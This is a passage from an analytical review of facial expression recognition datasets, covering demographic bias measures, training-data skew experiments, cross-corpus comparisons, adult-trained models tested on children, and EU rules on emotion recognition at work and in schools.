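The two happy cells each add 10 to χ², the two angry cells each add 25, and the neutral cells add nothing. The total is 70, so V is √(0.07 / 1), or 0.26. V ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link), and 0.26 is a medium link by the paper's thresholds.

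The group recommends a measure called Ducher's Z for a single cell. It ranges from −1, when a combination is as rare as the totals allow, to 1, when it is as common as they allow, and is 0 when the combination is as common as expected. Angry women make up 5% of the invented corpus instead of the expected 10%, so their Z is −0.5.

Real corpora closely resemble this table. Women make up 50.5% of the faces in AffectNet's training images, but 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones, which gives a V of 0.19.

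V cannot show whether a link comes from the photographs or the annotators. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend ExpW because its links are the weakest among the diverse web corpora, but Chen and Joo found biased "happy" labels in it. A developer who chose ExpW for its low V would still train on those labels.

Among the 20 corpora, those recorded in laboratories cover few ages and ethnic groups but usually have almost no stereotypical bias, because each participant performs every emotion. Web corpora include more kinds of people but have stronger links between demographic group and emotion label. Of the two screen corpora, SFEW, which consists of still frames from AFEW's films, has stronger links for age, gender and race than CAER-S, which comes from television. The difference could come from stereotyped casting or from SFEW's small size of 1,766 images, since chance alone raises V in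 a small corpus.

### Comparing corpora with DSAP

A developer who wants to add a second corpus needs to know whether it brings in new people or more of the same. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, proposed a method for this, short for Demographic Similarity from Auxiliary Profiles. A classifier first estimates the age, gender and race of everyone in both corpora. The method then compares the shares *p* in one corpus with the shares *q* in the other:

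similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

If one corpus has 80% adults, 15% older people and 5% children, and another has 60%, 20% and 20%, the differences are 20, 5 and 15 percentage points. Half their sum is 20 points, so the similarity is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A fifth of the people in one corpus would have to change groups for the two to match.

The seven web corpora had very similar demographic mixes. Any two of them had a similarity above 0.81 for age, 0.94 for gender and 0.80 for race. Combining AffectNet with FER2013, another large web corpus, adds photographs but hardly changes the mix of people.

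Each laboratory corpus is narrow, but laboratory corpora differ more from one another than web corpora do. JAFFE, which shows ten Japanese women, and ADFES, a Dutch corpus, have a similarity of 0.91 for age and 0 for race. Most laboratory corpora mainly show people in their twenties. The exception is LIRIS-CSE, which shows 12 children and resembles no other corpus in age. A narrow corpus can be a useful addition because it contains people whom the web corpora mostly lack.

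SFEW, which consists of film frames, is closest in age distribution to GEMEP, the laboratory corpus of ten actors, since both are divided fairly evenly between people in their twenties and thirties. In SFEW's official split, men make up 53% of the training images but 69% of the test images, so a model that worked better on men would get an inflated score. The other six corpora with an official split had a similarity above 0.9 between the training and test sets.

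The researchers also used the method to compare each corpus with an ideal one in which all groups were the same size, and the average similarity was only 0.46. For stereotypical bias, they compared the people under each label with everyone else in the corpus, and the average similarity was 0.91. They concluded that unequal group sizes are a larger bias than stereotyping in these corpora. That conclusion depends on the choice of ideal, and few developers need equal numbers of babies and thirty-year-olds. Using the world's actual age distribution instead raised the similarity for age, but only by about 0.06. The similarity scores also don't measure how much a skew harms a model.

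### Errors in the demographic labels

All these figures are based on estimates by FairFace, a classifier trained on the photo collection of the same name. It assigns each person to one of two genders, one of seven races and one of nine age bands, based on how strangers labelled the training photographs. Its reported accuracy for gender is 92% to 98%, and its age estimates are less reliable.

The classifier made some obvious mistakes. It labeled some women in JAFFE as Southeast Asian, though everyone in that dataset is Japanese, and some people in iSAFE as non-Indian, though everyone in it is Indian. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues argue that using the same classifier for every corpus at least keeps the errors similar. This helps more when the corpora contain similar photographs, because the classifier may make different mistakes on sharp studio portraits than on dim film frames.

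### Changing the training data on purpose

Measuring a skew does not reveal its effect. To find that out, researchers have to change the skew, keep everything else the same, and train a new model. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, did this with AffectNet:

1. They used FairFace to label everyone in AffectNet as female or male, and kept equal numbers of both for each of seven emotions.
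2. From this pool they drew 88 training sets, each with about 117,000 images and the same mix of emotions.
3. In 11 of the sets, the share of women ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points and was the same for every emotion. This is representational bias.
4. In the other 77, the share of women varied in the same way for one emotion only, and stayed at 50% for the rest. This is stereotypical bias.
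5. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on each set, repeated the whole process three times, and measured recall for women and men on AffectNet's usual test images.

The table shows women's recall minus men's, in percentage points, for the most extreme sets.

| What the researchers changed | No women | No men |
|---|---|---|
| All emotions (average gap) | −6 | +7 |
| Angry faces only (gap for anger) | −44 | +47 |
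| Neutral faces only (gap for neutral) | −69 | +76 |

The gap at the extremes reached about 60 points for happy faces and between 20 and 50 for the other four emotions. Removing women from the entire set had a large effect only on anger, where the gap was 24 points.

Removing women only from the angry faces did more damage than removing them from the whole dataset, even though it removed fewer women. The training data still contain thousands of women, none of them angry, so a model can lower its training error by learning that women are never angry. When the data contain no women at all, gender doesn't help the model predict emotion. The model learns what anger looks like on men, and much of that also applies to women.

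The training sets meant to exclude women probably still contained some. If FairFace misjudges the gender of 5% of women and 5% of men, the supposedly all-male set contains more than 6,000 women, who could have helped the model. Leaving out a group entirely may therefore do more harm than the experiment suggests. These errors don't undermine the comparison between the two kinds of skew, because the same misjudged women were among the angry faces in both.

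Real corpora are less extreme. Women make up 28% of AffectNet's angry faces, and linear interpolation between the two extremes would put the gap for anger at about 18 points. The true effect is probably smaller, since the gaps tended to grow faster near the extremes, but it would still matter to anyone who uses the model to detect anger.

An earlier experiment by the same group had suggested that small skews are harmless. In *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) changed the share of women among the angry or happy faces in FER+, a relabelled version of FER2013. Each training set had about 9,500 images, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

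| Training set | Recall for men | Recall for women |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, no women among the angry faces | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| Anger, balanced | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Anger, no men among the angry faces | 55.9% | 76.0% |
| Happiness, no women among the happy faces | 89.1% | 78.0% |
| Happiness, balanced | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Happiness, no men among the happy faces | 72.9% | 87.9% |

The gap for anger stayed near its usual level as long as each gender made up at least about 44% of the angry faces. For happiness, the minimum was about 38%. The researchers called this range a safe zone. FER+ would fall outside it for anger, since women make up only 36% of its angry faces.

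They found no such zone in the later work with AffectNet, where even small skews affected the model. They suspect the larger training sets are the reason, but the network was also different and had been pretrained on other images. The effect may also have been present on FER+ but too small to see, since the gap for anger varied by 3 to 5 points from run to run. I would not rely on a safe zone when choosing a corpus.

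Skews in several labels can add up. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also varied the gender balance of happy and angry faces at the same time. When one gender was missing from both labels, the model gave people of that gender the remaining labels too often. When the two labels were skewed in opposite directions, as they are in most web corpora, the effect was mostly limited to those labels. Recall for anger was about 40% with balanced data and about 10% for a gender with no angry faces in training.

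Recall for happy women was below 40% when the happy faces in the training data included no women, but above 85% once women made up more than a tenth of those faces. Recall for anger improved more gradually. A modest number of examples may be enough for an expression as distinctive as a smile.

These experiments cover only gender, and the researchers warn against assuming that other groups behave the same way. Age may well differ, since in Wang's retraining experiment, training on older faces instead of young ones raised accuracy on older people, even though no emotion was linked to age in the training data. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) identifies unequal representation, particularly of ages and races, as the main source of bias in expression corpora. Its model tests also point to scenario bias, since lighting, backgrounds and gestures specific to one corpus made it harder for models to work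 on another.

### Twenty-four corpora compared by what models learn

Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, compared 24 corpora by training models on them. They converted the corpora to greyscale face images of the same size, trained two modern networks five times on each, and tested every trained model on every corpus, for a total of 240 training runs and 5,760 tests.

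They summarised the results with three measures, all based on F1:

- Local similarity is the score of models trained and tested on the same corpus.
- Global similarity is the average score of models trained on one corpus and tested on the other 23.
- Paired similarity divides the score on corpus B after training on corpus A by the score on B after training on B itself.

If models trained on A score 0.45 on B, and models trained on B score 0.50 on B, the paired similarity is 0.9. A would then be a nearly complete substitute for B.

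| Corpus | Material | Local similarity | Global similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | Web photographs | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| FER2013 | Web photographs | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| RAF-DB | Web photographs | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| RaFD | Posed | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| FACES | Posed | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| SFEW | Film frames | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| BioVidEmo | Induced, mostly adults | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| LIRIS-CSE | Induced, children | 0.43 | 0.19 |
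| ElderReact | Induced, older people | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| EmoReact | Induced, children | 0.48 | 0.10 |

A model's score on the corpus it was trained on is a poor guide to how well it will do on others. Models trained on RaFD were almost perfect on RaFD and mediocre on other corpora. AffectNet was hard even for models trained on it, but those models did best on other corpora. On two small corpora, they even beat models trained on those corpora. Gaya-Morey and colleagues recommend putting size before label quality, but their results do not separate the effect of size from that of variety, since AffectNet has more of both. Training on a few thousand randomly chosen AffectNet images would help separate the two. The web corpora may also share some photographs, which would raise the scores of models trained on one and tested on another.

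Across all 24 corpora, 55% of the images show people between 20 and 40, and only 7% show anyone over 60. Every corpus has an age imbalance, although not always in the same direction. The large web corpora consist mainly of adults, while specialised ones such as EmoReact and ElderReact each consist mainly of one other age group. No posed corpus covers the whole range from childhood to old age.

### Why the induced reactions did so badly

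The four corpora of induced reactions were among the weakest on nearly every measure. Gaya-Morey and colleagues concluded that these reactions, which they call spontaneous expressions, are harder to recognise and that the corpora are unsuitable for models that work from still images. Their advice is sound for anyone who plans to use the corpora as they did, but their explanation is less certain because the way they extracted the images may have made many of the labels inaccurate.

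For EmoReact, ElderReact and LIRIS-CSE, the researchers took five frames at equal intervals from each clip and gave each frame the clip's label. If a child in a five-second clip smiles for one second, perhaps one of the five frames shows the smile. The other four show the child listening or talking but are still labeled "happy". A model trained on such frames learns from mostly mislabeled examples, and a correct answer on a similar test frame counts as an error. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

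Two other video corpora, CK+ and MMI, had much higher local scores, at 0.94 and 0.61. Their expressions are posed, and the researchers took a neutral frame and two frames showing the target expression from each video. BioVidEmo was sampled the same way but scored only 0.36, so poor sampling probably doesn't fully explain its low score. It could still contribute, because a person's reaction to a film may be weak or come at an unexpected moment, and the chosen frames could miss it.

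EmoReact's global score of 0.10 may be the result of models giving nearly the same answer every time. EmoReact has only four of the study's seven emotions, and the tests of its models used only the emotions in their training data. If those four were equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would have an F1 of 0.4 for that emotion and 0 for the other three, an average of 0.10. The researchers describe the weakest results as close to random guessing among seven emotions, which would score about 0.14. That does not explain EmoReact's score, because random guessing among four equally common emotions would score about 0.25.

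The global measure also puts corpora of real reactions at a disadvantage, because 13 of the 24 corpora consist of posed expressions and much of the score therefore reflects how well a model recognises posed faces. A corpus of real reactions could rank last even if it is good training material for a product that analyses real reactions.

To test whether still images are the problem, researchers could ask people to label the individual frames, discard those without a visible expression, and retrain the same networks. They could also train a video model on the original clips. If the networks trained on the remaining frames did nearly as well as the video model, the problem would be how the frames were sampled. Kim, Küster and colleagues' result for peak images makes this plausible.

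### Rebalancing, reweighting and synthetic faces

The simplest remedy for a skewed corpus is to discard images from the larger group, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend for corpora collected from the web. In their experiment, which kept the training set the same size, changing the angry faces from all men to an equal mix of men and women raised recall for angry women by 21 points and lowered it for angry men by 5.

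Balancing usually makes the training set smaller. AffectNet has 6,962 photographs of angry women and 17,803 of angry men, so equal numbers would mean discarding 10,841 photographs of angry men. Balancing by race removes an even larger share. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, estimated that 64.4% of AffectNet's training images show white people, and balancing seven racial groups within each emotion means cutting all of them to the size of the smallest. If the resulting model is worse, the loss of data could be the cause, so any test of balancing needs a comparison with unbalanced sets of similar size. The researchers therefore also drew subsets of various sizes that kept AffectNet's original mix.

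Some gaps also remain after balancing. On FER+, with equal numbers of women and men for every emotion, recall was still about 8 points higher for men on both disgust and fear. The figure for disgust is very uncertain because the reported percentages fit a test set with only about 15 disgusted faces of each gender.

Reweighting keeps all the images and makes some count more during training. For two genders, the weight of an image is

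weight = images with this label / (2 × images with this label and gender)

Weighting each image of an angry woman in AffectNet by 1.78 and each image of an angry man by 0.70 would give both groups the same total influence. Weighting can't help when a combination is missing, as in FER+, which has nobody aged 70 or over with the label "disgust". It can also fail when a group is very small. Lifespan, a corpus of posed adult faces, has seven images of disgust, and a model trained with large weights on them may memorise those seven people.

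Gaya-Morey and colleagues weighted the emotions in this way in all their models, but did not weight age groups or genders. Models trained on Lifespan scored 0.76 on Lifespan and 0.18 elsewhere, so weighting was not enough to make models trained on a small, uneven corpus work on other material. Because the researchers trained no models without weights, their results do not show whether weighting helped at all.

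Synthetic faces could fill the missing combinations of demographic group and emotion. An image generator can produce as many images of seventy-year-olds showing disgust as needed, without filming anyone. But the generator may have learned from the same kind of web photographs. If those included few older people showing disgust, it may put a young person's expression on an older face, and the recognition model would learn an expression that older people do not make. The results are also difficult to check automatically. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues excluded artificial faces from their survey of 20 corpora because demographic classifiers can be unreliable on them.

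A convincing test of synthetic older faces would have to use real photographs of older people who appear in neither the generator's training data nor the model's, because a higher score on other synthetic faces would prove very little. It would compare three versions of the same model, one trained on the original corpus, one with synthetic older faces added, and one with the same number of real older faces added. If the synthetic faces achieved half the gain of the real ones, they could still be useful to a developer who has no real ones.

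## Adult-trained models tested on children

Models trained mainly on adults often misread children's faces and voices, but the children's age may not be the main reason. The most detailed test so far, by Hallmen and colleagues, covers five face models and six datasets of children. Accuracy on photographs ranged from 48% to 96% and usually depended more on the dataset than on the model. On the largest set of photographs, the three best models scored within three points of untrained adults.

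### Early tests on photographs

In *Addressing Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Howard, Zhang and Horvitz tested Microsoft's commercial Emotion API on four sets of children's photographs. They used only photographs whose emotion most human raters had recognised. The API identified the emotion correctly in 83% of the photographs from the Radboud Faces Database (RaFD), 81% from the Dartmouth database, 62% from NIMH-ChEFS, which shows 10- to 17-year-olds, and 61% from a Brazilian set. The researchers expected about 88% accuracy for adults, but that figure came from different photographs.

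Fear had the lowest accuracy in every set, between 5% and 33%, and the service usually labelled it surprise. Howard and colleagues explain this by the action units the two expressions share. In the textbook patterns, both have raised eyebrows, raised upper eyelids and an open mouth. Fear adds lowered brows, tightened eyelids and stretched lips, so a child who produces only part of the fear pattern looks surprised.

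Bryant and Howard (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems*, tested eight commercial systems on five sets of photographs of children. People had recognised each of the six basic emotions in the selected photographs more than 80% of the time, but no system did that well on more than two. Affectiva's software found no face in 15% of the images. Sighthound scored 62% on children, compared with 76% on adults in an earlier test by another team, while Microsoft's service scored 59% on children and 61% on adults. The adult tests used different photographs, so neither difference measures the effect of age.

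Some teams trained models for children using images of very few children. *Training and Profiling a Pediatric Emotion Recognition Classifier on Mobile Devices* (Banerjee, Washington and colleagues, 2021) describes a model meant to run on a phone during therapy for autistic children. The team used 57,884 images, but only three of their sources were known to include children: 59 in NIMH-ChEFS, 80 in the Dartmouth database and ten in RaFD.

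Their best model still had an average recall of 65.1% on CAFE, a set of 1,192 photographs of 2- to 8-year-olds. LoBue and Thrasher (2015), in *The Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set*, asked 100 students to label the same photographs, and the students' average over the seven expressions works out at 65.3%. A model trained mostly on adults therefore matched untrained viewers, and its remaining errors may be due more to the photographs than to the training data.

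Adult images can also help when images of children are scarce. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2022), in *Adults as Augmentations for Children in Facial Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning*, trained a network to represent faces with the same expression similarly, and included adult faces in every training batch of children's faces. This typically beat the next best method by 2 to 3 points. The gain implies that adults and children share much of what makes an expression recognisable.

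### Children talking to a robot dog

The FAU Aibo Emotion Corpus, the standard corpus of children's emotional speech, contains about nine hours of German speech from 51 children who gave orders to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. According to *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (2019), the children believed that the robot was responding to them, but a hidden operator made it perform a fixed sequence of actions. It obeyed at first and later disobeyed, sometimes walking straight to a "poisoned" cup that the children were supposed to keep it away from. "Induced" describes this speech more accurately than "spontaneous", the term researchers usually use, because the robot's disobedience was meant to provoke the children.

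Five annotators labelled every word, and the corpus's creators merged the labels into either two classes (negative and everything else) or five (anger, emphatic, neutral, positive and rest). A 2009 competition used data from one school for training and from another for testing. *Convolutional RNN* (2016) reports 26 children in the training set and 25 in the test set.

The table compares models trained on the first school's children with models not trained on the corpus. The results for the trained models come from *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025). The others come from *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2026), which tested language models that accept sound.

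| Model | Trained on FAU Aibo | Average recall, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | No | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | No | 23.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | No | 25.3% |
| Winners in 2009 | Yes | 41.7% |
| Best network in 2025 | Yes | 45.4% |

On FAU Aibo, the untrained models barely beat guessing. On IEMOCAP, which has four emotions, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.4% and Qwen2.5-Omni 54.1%. The difference may not be due to the children's voices alone, because the two corpora also differ in language, in whether the speech is acted, and in their labels. In FAU Aibo, "emphatic" describes a way of speaking rather than an emotion, and "rest" is a leftover class whose name doesn't indicate what it contains. Tsangko and colleagues also added written descriptions of each clip's pitch, loudness and similar properties to the prompt, but this raised the FAU Aibo scores by only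 1 to 3 points.

The models trained on children did far better but still missed more than half of the test clips on average across the classes, even though they had learned from children of the same age speaking the same language to the same robot. With only two classes, where guessing would give 50%, the best score rose from 70.3% in 2009 to 71.7% in 2025. Even these small gains are somewhat overstated, because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues deliberately reported the settings that worked best on the test set. The difficulty remains without the age mismatch, so much of it must lie in the speech or its labels.

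Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also could not test models trained on FAU Aibo on other corpora because the dataset's labels are unusual. A direct comparison of children and adults would need German-speaking adults to steer the same disobedient robot, with the same annotators labelling both groups.

### Five models and six collections

All five models in the audit by Hallmen and colleagues were trained on AffectNet, and one was also trained on RAF-DB. The team found no record that any of them had been trained on a dataset of children. They tested every model on the same images and scored the answers in the same way, so a failure shared by all five is unlikely to be specific to one model. However, the five results are not independent evidence, because the models share training data. The last column gives their accuracy on AffectNet's usual test photographs, which mostly show adults.

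| Model | RaFD children | ChildEFES | NIMH-ChEFS | CAFE | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 96.3% | 75.9% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 59.4% |
| EmotiEffLib | 95.0% | 70.3% | 69.0% | 63.7% | 67.5% |
| DDAMFN++ | 96.3% | 74.1% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 88.7% | 60.1% | 48.0% | 49.2% | 56.2% |
| LibreFace | 66.2% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Photographs | 80 | 158 | 533 | 1,192 | about 4,000 |

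Every model did worse on CAFE than on RaFD. Both datasets are posed, although Hallmen and colleagues describe the drop as one from posed to naturalistic faces. According to LoBue and Thrasher, a photographer demonstrated each expression to the children in a laboratory and corrected them with prompts such as "show me those teeth!". Every child sat under the same lighting, in front of the same off-white background, and was covered by a sheet from the neck down. The drop therefore cannot show how the models perform on children's unposed expressions.

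CAFE's children are also younger than RaFD's, and its creators deliberately kept subtle and mixed expressions, some of which almost no viewers recognised. The students labelled 66% of the photographs correctly, so 64% is a respectable score.

The five models are not clearly more accurate on adults either. Their average accuracy is 59.5% on the children in CAFE and 58.2% on AffectNet, with two models scoring higher on CAFE and three on AffectNet. A low score on CAFE is therefore no evidence of an age gap, because the same models score just as low on the kind of photographs they were trained on. The comparison doesn't prove that age makes no difference, since AffectNet's photographs come from the web and its annotators often disagreed with one another.

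The two video collections were harder. On LIRIS-CSE, which shows 12 children reacting to videos, the models were right for between 30% and 42% of the clips, while always answering "happy" would be right for 34.2%. On EmoReact, the average AUC was between 0.54 and 0.62, and the models recognised only happiness noticeably better than chance.

As in the comparison of 24 corpora, the models analysed single frames while the labels described whole clips. Hallmen and colleagues tried selecting the frame with the most facial movement, but this did not help because that frame usually showed a child in mid-word. Adult training again explains only part of the weak results, since EmoReact's own baseline, trained on these children with both sound and video, reached just 0.64.

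### Open mouths read as surprise

The clearest error pattern involves open mouths. On CAFE, the models correctly classified 46% of open-mouth faces and 69% of closed-mouth faces. They labeled 65% of the misclassified open-mouth faces "surprise". The share of "surprise" labels also rose with the estimated strength of AU26, the jaw drop, from 7% in the third of faces with the weakest jaw drop to 51% in the third with the strongest. If the calculation included correctly classified surprised faces, they would contribute to this rise.

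The gap between 46% for open mouths and 69% for closed ones partly reflects which expressions are in each group. Hallmen and colleagues noticed this problem but appear to have the detail backwards. They write that CAFE's children posed surprise only with closed mouths, whereas LoBue and Thrasher write that the children posed it only with open mouths. If the audit counted the 103 surprised faces as closed-mouth, it put some of the easiest open-mouth photographs for these models in the wrong group. If the models got, say, 90% of those faces right, grouping them with CAFE's 482 other open-mouth photographs would change the scores to about 54% for open mouths and 65% for closed ones, shrinking the gap from 23 points to about 12.

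The team's correction avoids this problem by averaging accuracy over the six expressions that appear in both groups, which excludes surprise. The gap is then 10 to 21 points, depending on the model.

People also have more difficulty with open mouths. Over the same six expressions, the students' accuracy averaged 70% for closed mouths and 56% for open ones, a gap of 14 points. They recognised 86% of neutral faces with closed mouths but only 40% of those with open mouths. Open mouths evidently make these photographs harder to read, so most of the models' gap may not be a fault in the models. The models also did nearly as well as the students on fear. On average, they recognised 38% of CAFE's frightened faces, compared with the students' 42%, and called 56% surprised. Still, the models label so many different expressions "surprise" that their errors are more systematic than one would want in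 a product.

The audit also did not compare open and closed mouths in adults. Gunes and Churamani (2023), in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, give a reason to expect similar errors in adults. They applied models trained on public face corpora, including AffectNet and RAF-DB, to adults doing simulated office tasks. The models produced labels such as "surprise" when people were only concentrating. The paper gives no error rate for these examples.

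Training on children can even teach a model the faulty rule that an open mouth means surprise. In *Deep Adaptation of Adult-Child Facial Expressions by Fusing Landmark Features*, Witherow, Samad and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that aligns a network's measurements of adult and child faces, so that one model can serve both. They used CAFE's open-mouth photographs of surprise and its closed-mouth photographs of every other expression. The rule holds for all 707 of these images, so testing on held-back images from the same selection could not reveal whether a model had learned it.

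### Ten South Asian children

CAFE records each child's ethnicity, so groups can be compared. Pooled over the five models, accuracy was 61% for White children, 60% for Black children and 53% for South Asian children. Hallmen and colleagues suggest that South Asian faces are rare in the corpora used for training. They also argue that skin tone cannot explain the errors, because the models did equally well on Black and White children.

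The result for South Asian children is based on ten children. The team resampled by child rather than by photograph, which is the right approach when each child appears several times, and obtained a *p*-value of 0.02. But it also compared results by other ethnic groups, gender, age, gaze and mouth position. If there were no real differences, five independent comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value that low about 10% of the time. The team rightly calls the finding exploratory. All five models showed the same drop, but this adds little evidence because they were all tested on the same ten children.

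These ten children may also have posed less clearly than the others. Anyone with access to CAFE could check this, because LoBue and Thrasher published the share of students who recognised each photograph. If the students were also about 8 points less accurate on these children, that would be enough to explain the models' lower accuracy. If the students did equally well on all groups, the case for demographic bias in the models would be much stronger, though still based on very few children.

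### Fitting a new last layer

A face model does its work in two stages. Most of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe the face. The last layer then combines these features into a score for each emotion:

score for an emotion = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + constant

The model outputs the emotion with the highest score. It can fail because its features miss something or because its last layer weights them badly.

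In an invented example, a model's last layer uses two features, jaw opening *j* and eyebrow raising *b*, each between 0 and 1. It outputs "surprise" when 2*j* + *b* − 1 is above zero. A talking child with *j* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 scores 0.9, so the model wrongly labels the child "surprise". Changing only the weights, to give 0.5*j* + 2*b* − 1, corrects the error. The same child now scores −0.35, while a surprised child with *j* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.9 scores 1.25, so the model labels both correctly.

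Hallmen and colleagues used a linear probe to find out which stage was failing:

1. They froze the main part of each network, so that its features could not change.
2. They ran CAFE's photographs through it and saved the features.
3. They trained a new last layer on the features and labels of 108 children.
4. They tested it on the other 46 children and compared it with the original last layer.

The models classified between 48% and 66% of the test photographs correctly with their original last layers, and between 75% and 91% with the new ones. OpenFace 3.0 improved most, from 48.4% to 85.9%. The team concluded that the features already describe children's expressions well and that most of the problem comes from a last layer fitted to adults.

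The first half of this conclusion is well supported, at least for CAFE, but the second half needs a comparison that the audit does not include. A layer trained on CAFE learns about children, but it also learns how CAFE's photographer asked for each expression. For example, disgusted children with open mouths stick out their tongues, and nobody in the set shows surprise with closed lips. The new layer scored 91%, while untrained adult students scored 66%, which suggests that the layer learned some of these patterns. The students might also have improved considerably after studying several hundred labelled photographs.

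In a second experiment, the team trained last layers on adults and children together, counting each child's image ten times, and compared them with last layers trained the same way on adults only. The table gives accuracy on people not in the training data.

| Model | CAFE, adults only → with children | NIMH-ChEFS, adults only → with children | AffectNet, adults only → with children |
|---|---|---|---|
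| EmotiEffLib | 60.6% → 86.5% | 70.4% → 85.8% | 68.3% → 67.8% |
| EmoNet | 65.7% → 86.5% | 74.7% → 91.4% | 61.0% → 59.5% |
| DDAMFN++ | 59.0% → 85.9% | 59.9% → 78.4% | 63.9% → 63.2% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 60.3% → 84.9% | 55.6% → 83.3% | 58.4% → 57.5% |
| LibreFace | 58.0% → 81.1% | 64.8% → 77.8% | 57.0% → 56.0% |

Accuracy on children rose by 13 to 28 points on these two sets, and accuracy on AffectNet fell by at most 1.5 points. On ChildEFES, only three of the five models improved. For EmotiEffLib, the new layer also cut the share of open-mouth CAFE faces wrongly labelled "surprise" from 38% to 7%. Most of the gain on CAFE came from the first 10 to 25 children, or about 80 to 190 photographs, which a developer could collect in a few days with parental consent.

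OpenFace 3.0 shows why the adults-only layer is a useful comparison. The released model scored 49.2% on CAFE, and refitting its last layer to AffectNet's photographs raised this to about 60%. Roughly a third of its total improvement therefore came without training on children's faces.

The gains mostly did not carry over to other sets of children's photographs. When the team trained the last layer on three of the sets and tested it on the fourth, accuracy rose by an average of 5 points for DDAMFN++ and 4 for OpenFace 3.0, stayed about the same for EmotiEffLib, and fell for EmoNet and LibreFace. LibreFace lost 18 points on NIMH-ChEFS. If training on adults were the main problem, training on almost any set of children's photographs should have improved accuracy on the others.

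"Children" is arguably too broad a group. CAFE's youngest are two, while NIMH-ChEFS goes up to 17, and a toddler's face may have no more in common with a teenager's than with an adult's. A fairer test would train only on CAFE's four- to six-year-olds and test on ChildEFES, whose children are the same ages. Either way, the practical advice for developers is to collect examples from the children who will use the product, in the place where they will use it.

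### Separating age from recording conditions

There are good reasons to expect age to have some effect. According to *Infant AFAR*, infants have larger eyes, smaller jaws relative to the face and smoother skin than adults, all of which could cause errors in a program that detects action units. It also notes that detectors trained on adults do worse in new settings even when the people are of similar age. *Bridging the gap in FER* reports that, in the test of FaceReader on computer-generated faces, the program's results closely matched people's judgments for the adult age groups but not for children. Lighting and pose are easy to keep constant in generated faces, so this is some evidence that age itself matters, provided the generator produces realistic expressions on young faces.

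Other results suggest that the situation affects performance. EmoNet's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for valence was 0.68 on AffectNet's photographs, but fell to 0.21 on Aff-Wild2's videos of adults and 0.22 on EmoReact's videos of children. The two drops could have different causes and be similar in size by coincidence, and this is only one model, but the result gives no sign of an additional loss from age. Hallmen and colleagues draw the same conclusion about valence.

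They are less cautious about expressions, where they have no equivalent comparison. Their only adult photographs come from AffectNet, the corpus the models were trained on. A model could lose accuracy on any new collection, of adults or children, and then improve once its last layer is refitted to that collection. Wang's experiment with older adults shows how large this gain can be. For one model, training the last layer only on young adults from the same studio produced nearly half of the improvement on older people. CAFE has no adults photographed under the same conditions, so nobody can tell how much of its 21- to 27-point gain comes from adapting to children and how much from adapting to the collection.

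RaFD contains both adults and children, so it allows a rough check. EmoNet and DDAMFN++ classified 96.3% of the children's photographs correctly. Even if they were perfect on the adults, their accuracy on the children would be less than 4 points lower. However, the sample has only ten children, and the clear, frontal poses may hide a difference that would appear with weaker expressions. Children who judged these faces also did about equally well on both groups, recognising 72% of the expressions on the adults' faces in *Validating the Radboud faces database from a child's perspective* and about 70% on the children's in *Validation of the child models of the Radboud Faces Database by children*.

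Running the five models on RaFD's adults would be an easy first step, but a proper study would need new recordings. Researchers would film adults and children of several ages in the same room, with the same camera, first posing and then reacting to videos. The videos would have to affect both groups, and researchers would ask everyone what they felt. The same annotators would label all the clips, and other viewers would judge them to show whether people also find one group harder to read. If accuracy varied between people as much as in the earlier IEMOCAP example, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 63 adults and 63 children in each age group.

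The researchers could then refit the last layer twice, once on the adults and once on an equal number of children, and test both versions on children they had held back. Suppose the original model was right for 60% of those children's clips, the version fitted to adults for 75%, and the version fitted to children for 80%. Fifteen points of the improvement would come from adapting to the recording conditions and labels, and five from adapting to the children's age.

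## Use in schools, workplaces and products, and the legal response

Since February 2025, European Union law has banned AI that detects the emotions of workers and pupils from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies may still sell emotion recognition in the EU for most other purposes, and the rule requiring them to train and test it on suitable data does not apply until December 2027. Researchers know much more about the errors these systems make in tests than about how those errors have affected people.

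### Whom the software judges

Some employers use webcams to check whether staff are paying attention. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes tools that capture workers' movements, body shifts and facial expressions for this purpose. These tools could mistake concentration for surprise, as models did in Gunes and Churamani's experiment with simulated office work. An employer could then give a worker a warning because of the error. This harm is plausible but not documented, since the experiment involved no real employer.

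In 2022, Zoom was considering "emotion AI" features (SiliconANGLE, 2022). The privacy group Fight for the Future campaigned against the plan because it feared misuse. The software would have assessed the emotions of anyone who joined a call, including customers, colleagues and job applicants, so training data from a single age group or situation would not have been enough.

In call centres, the main mismatch is probably between emotional training clips and routine conversation. A system that handled neutral speech as badly as Bano and colleagues' film-trained model would flag many calm customers as upset.

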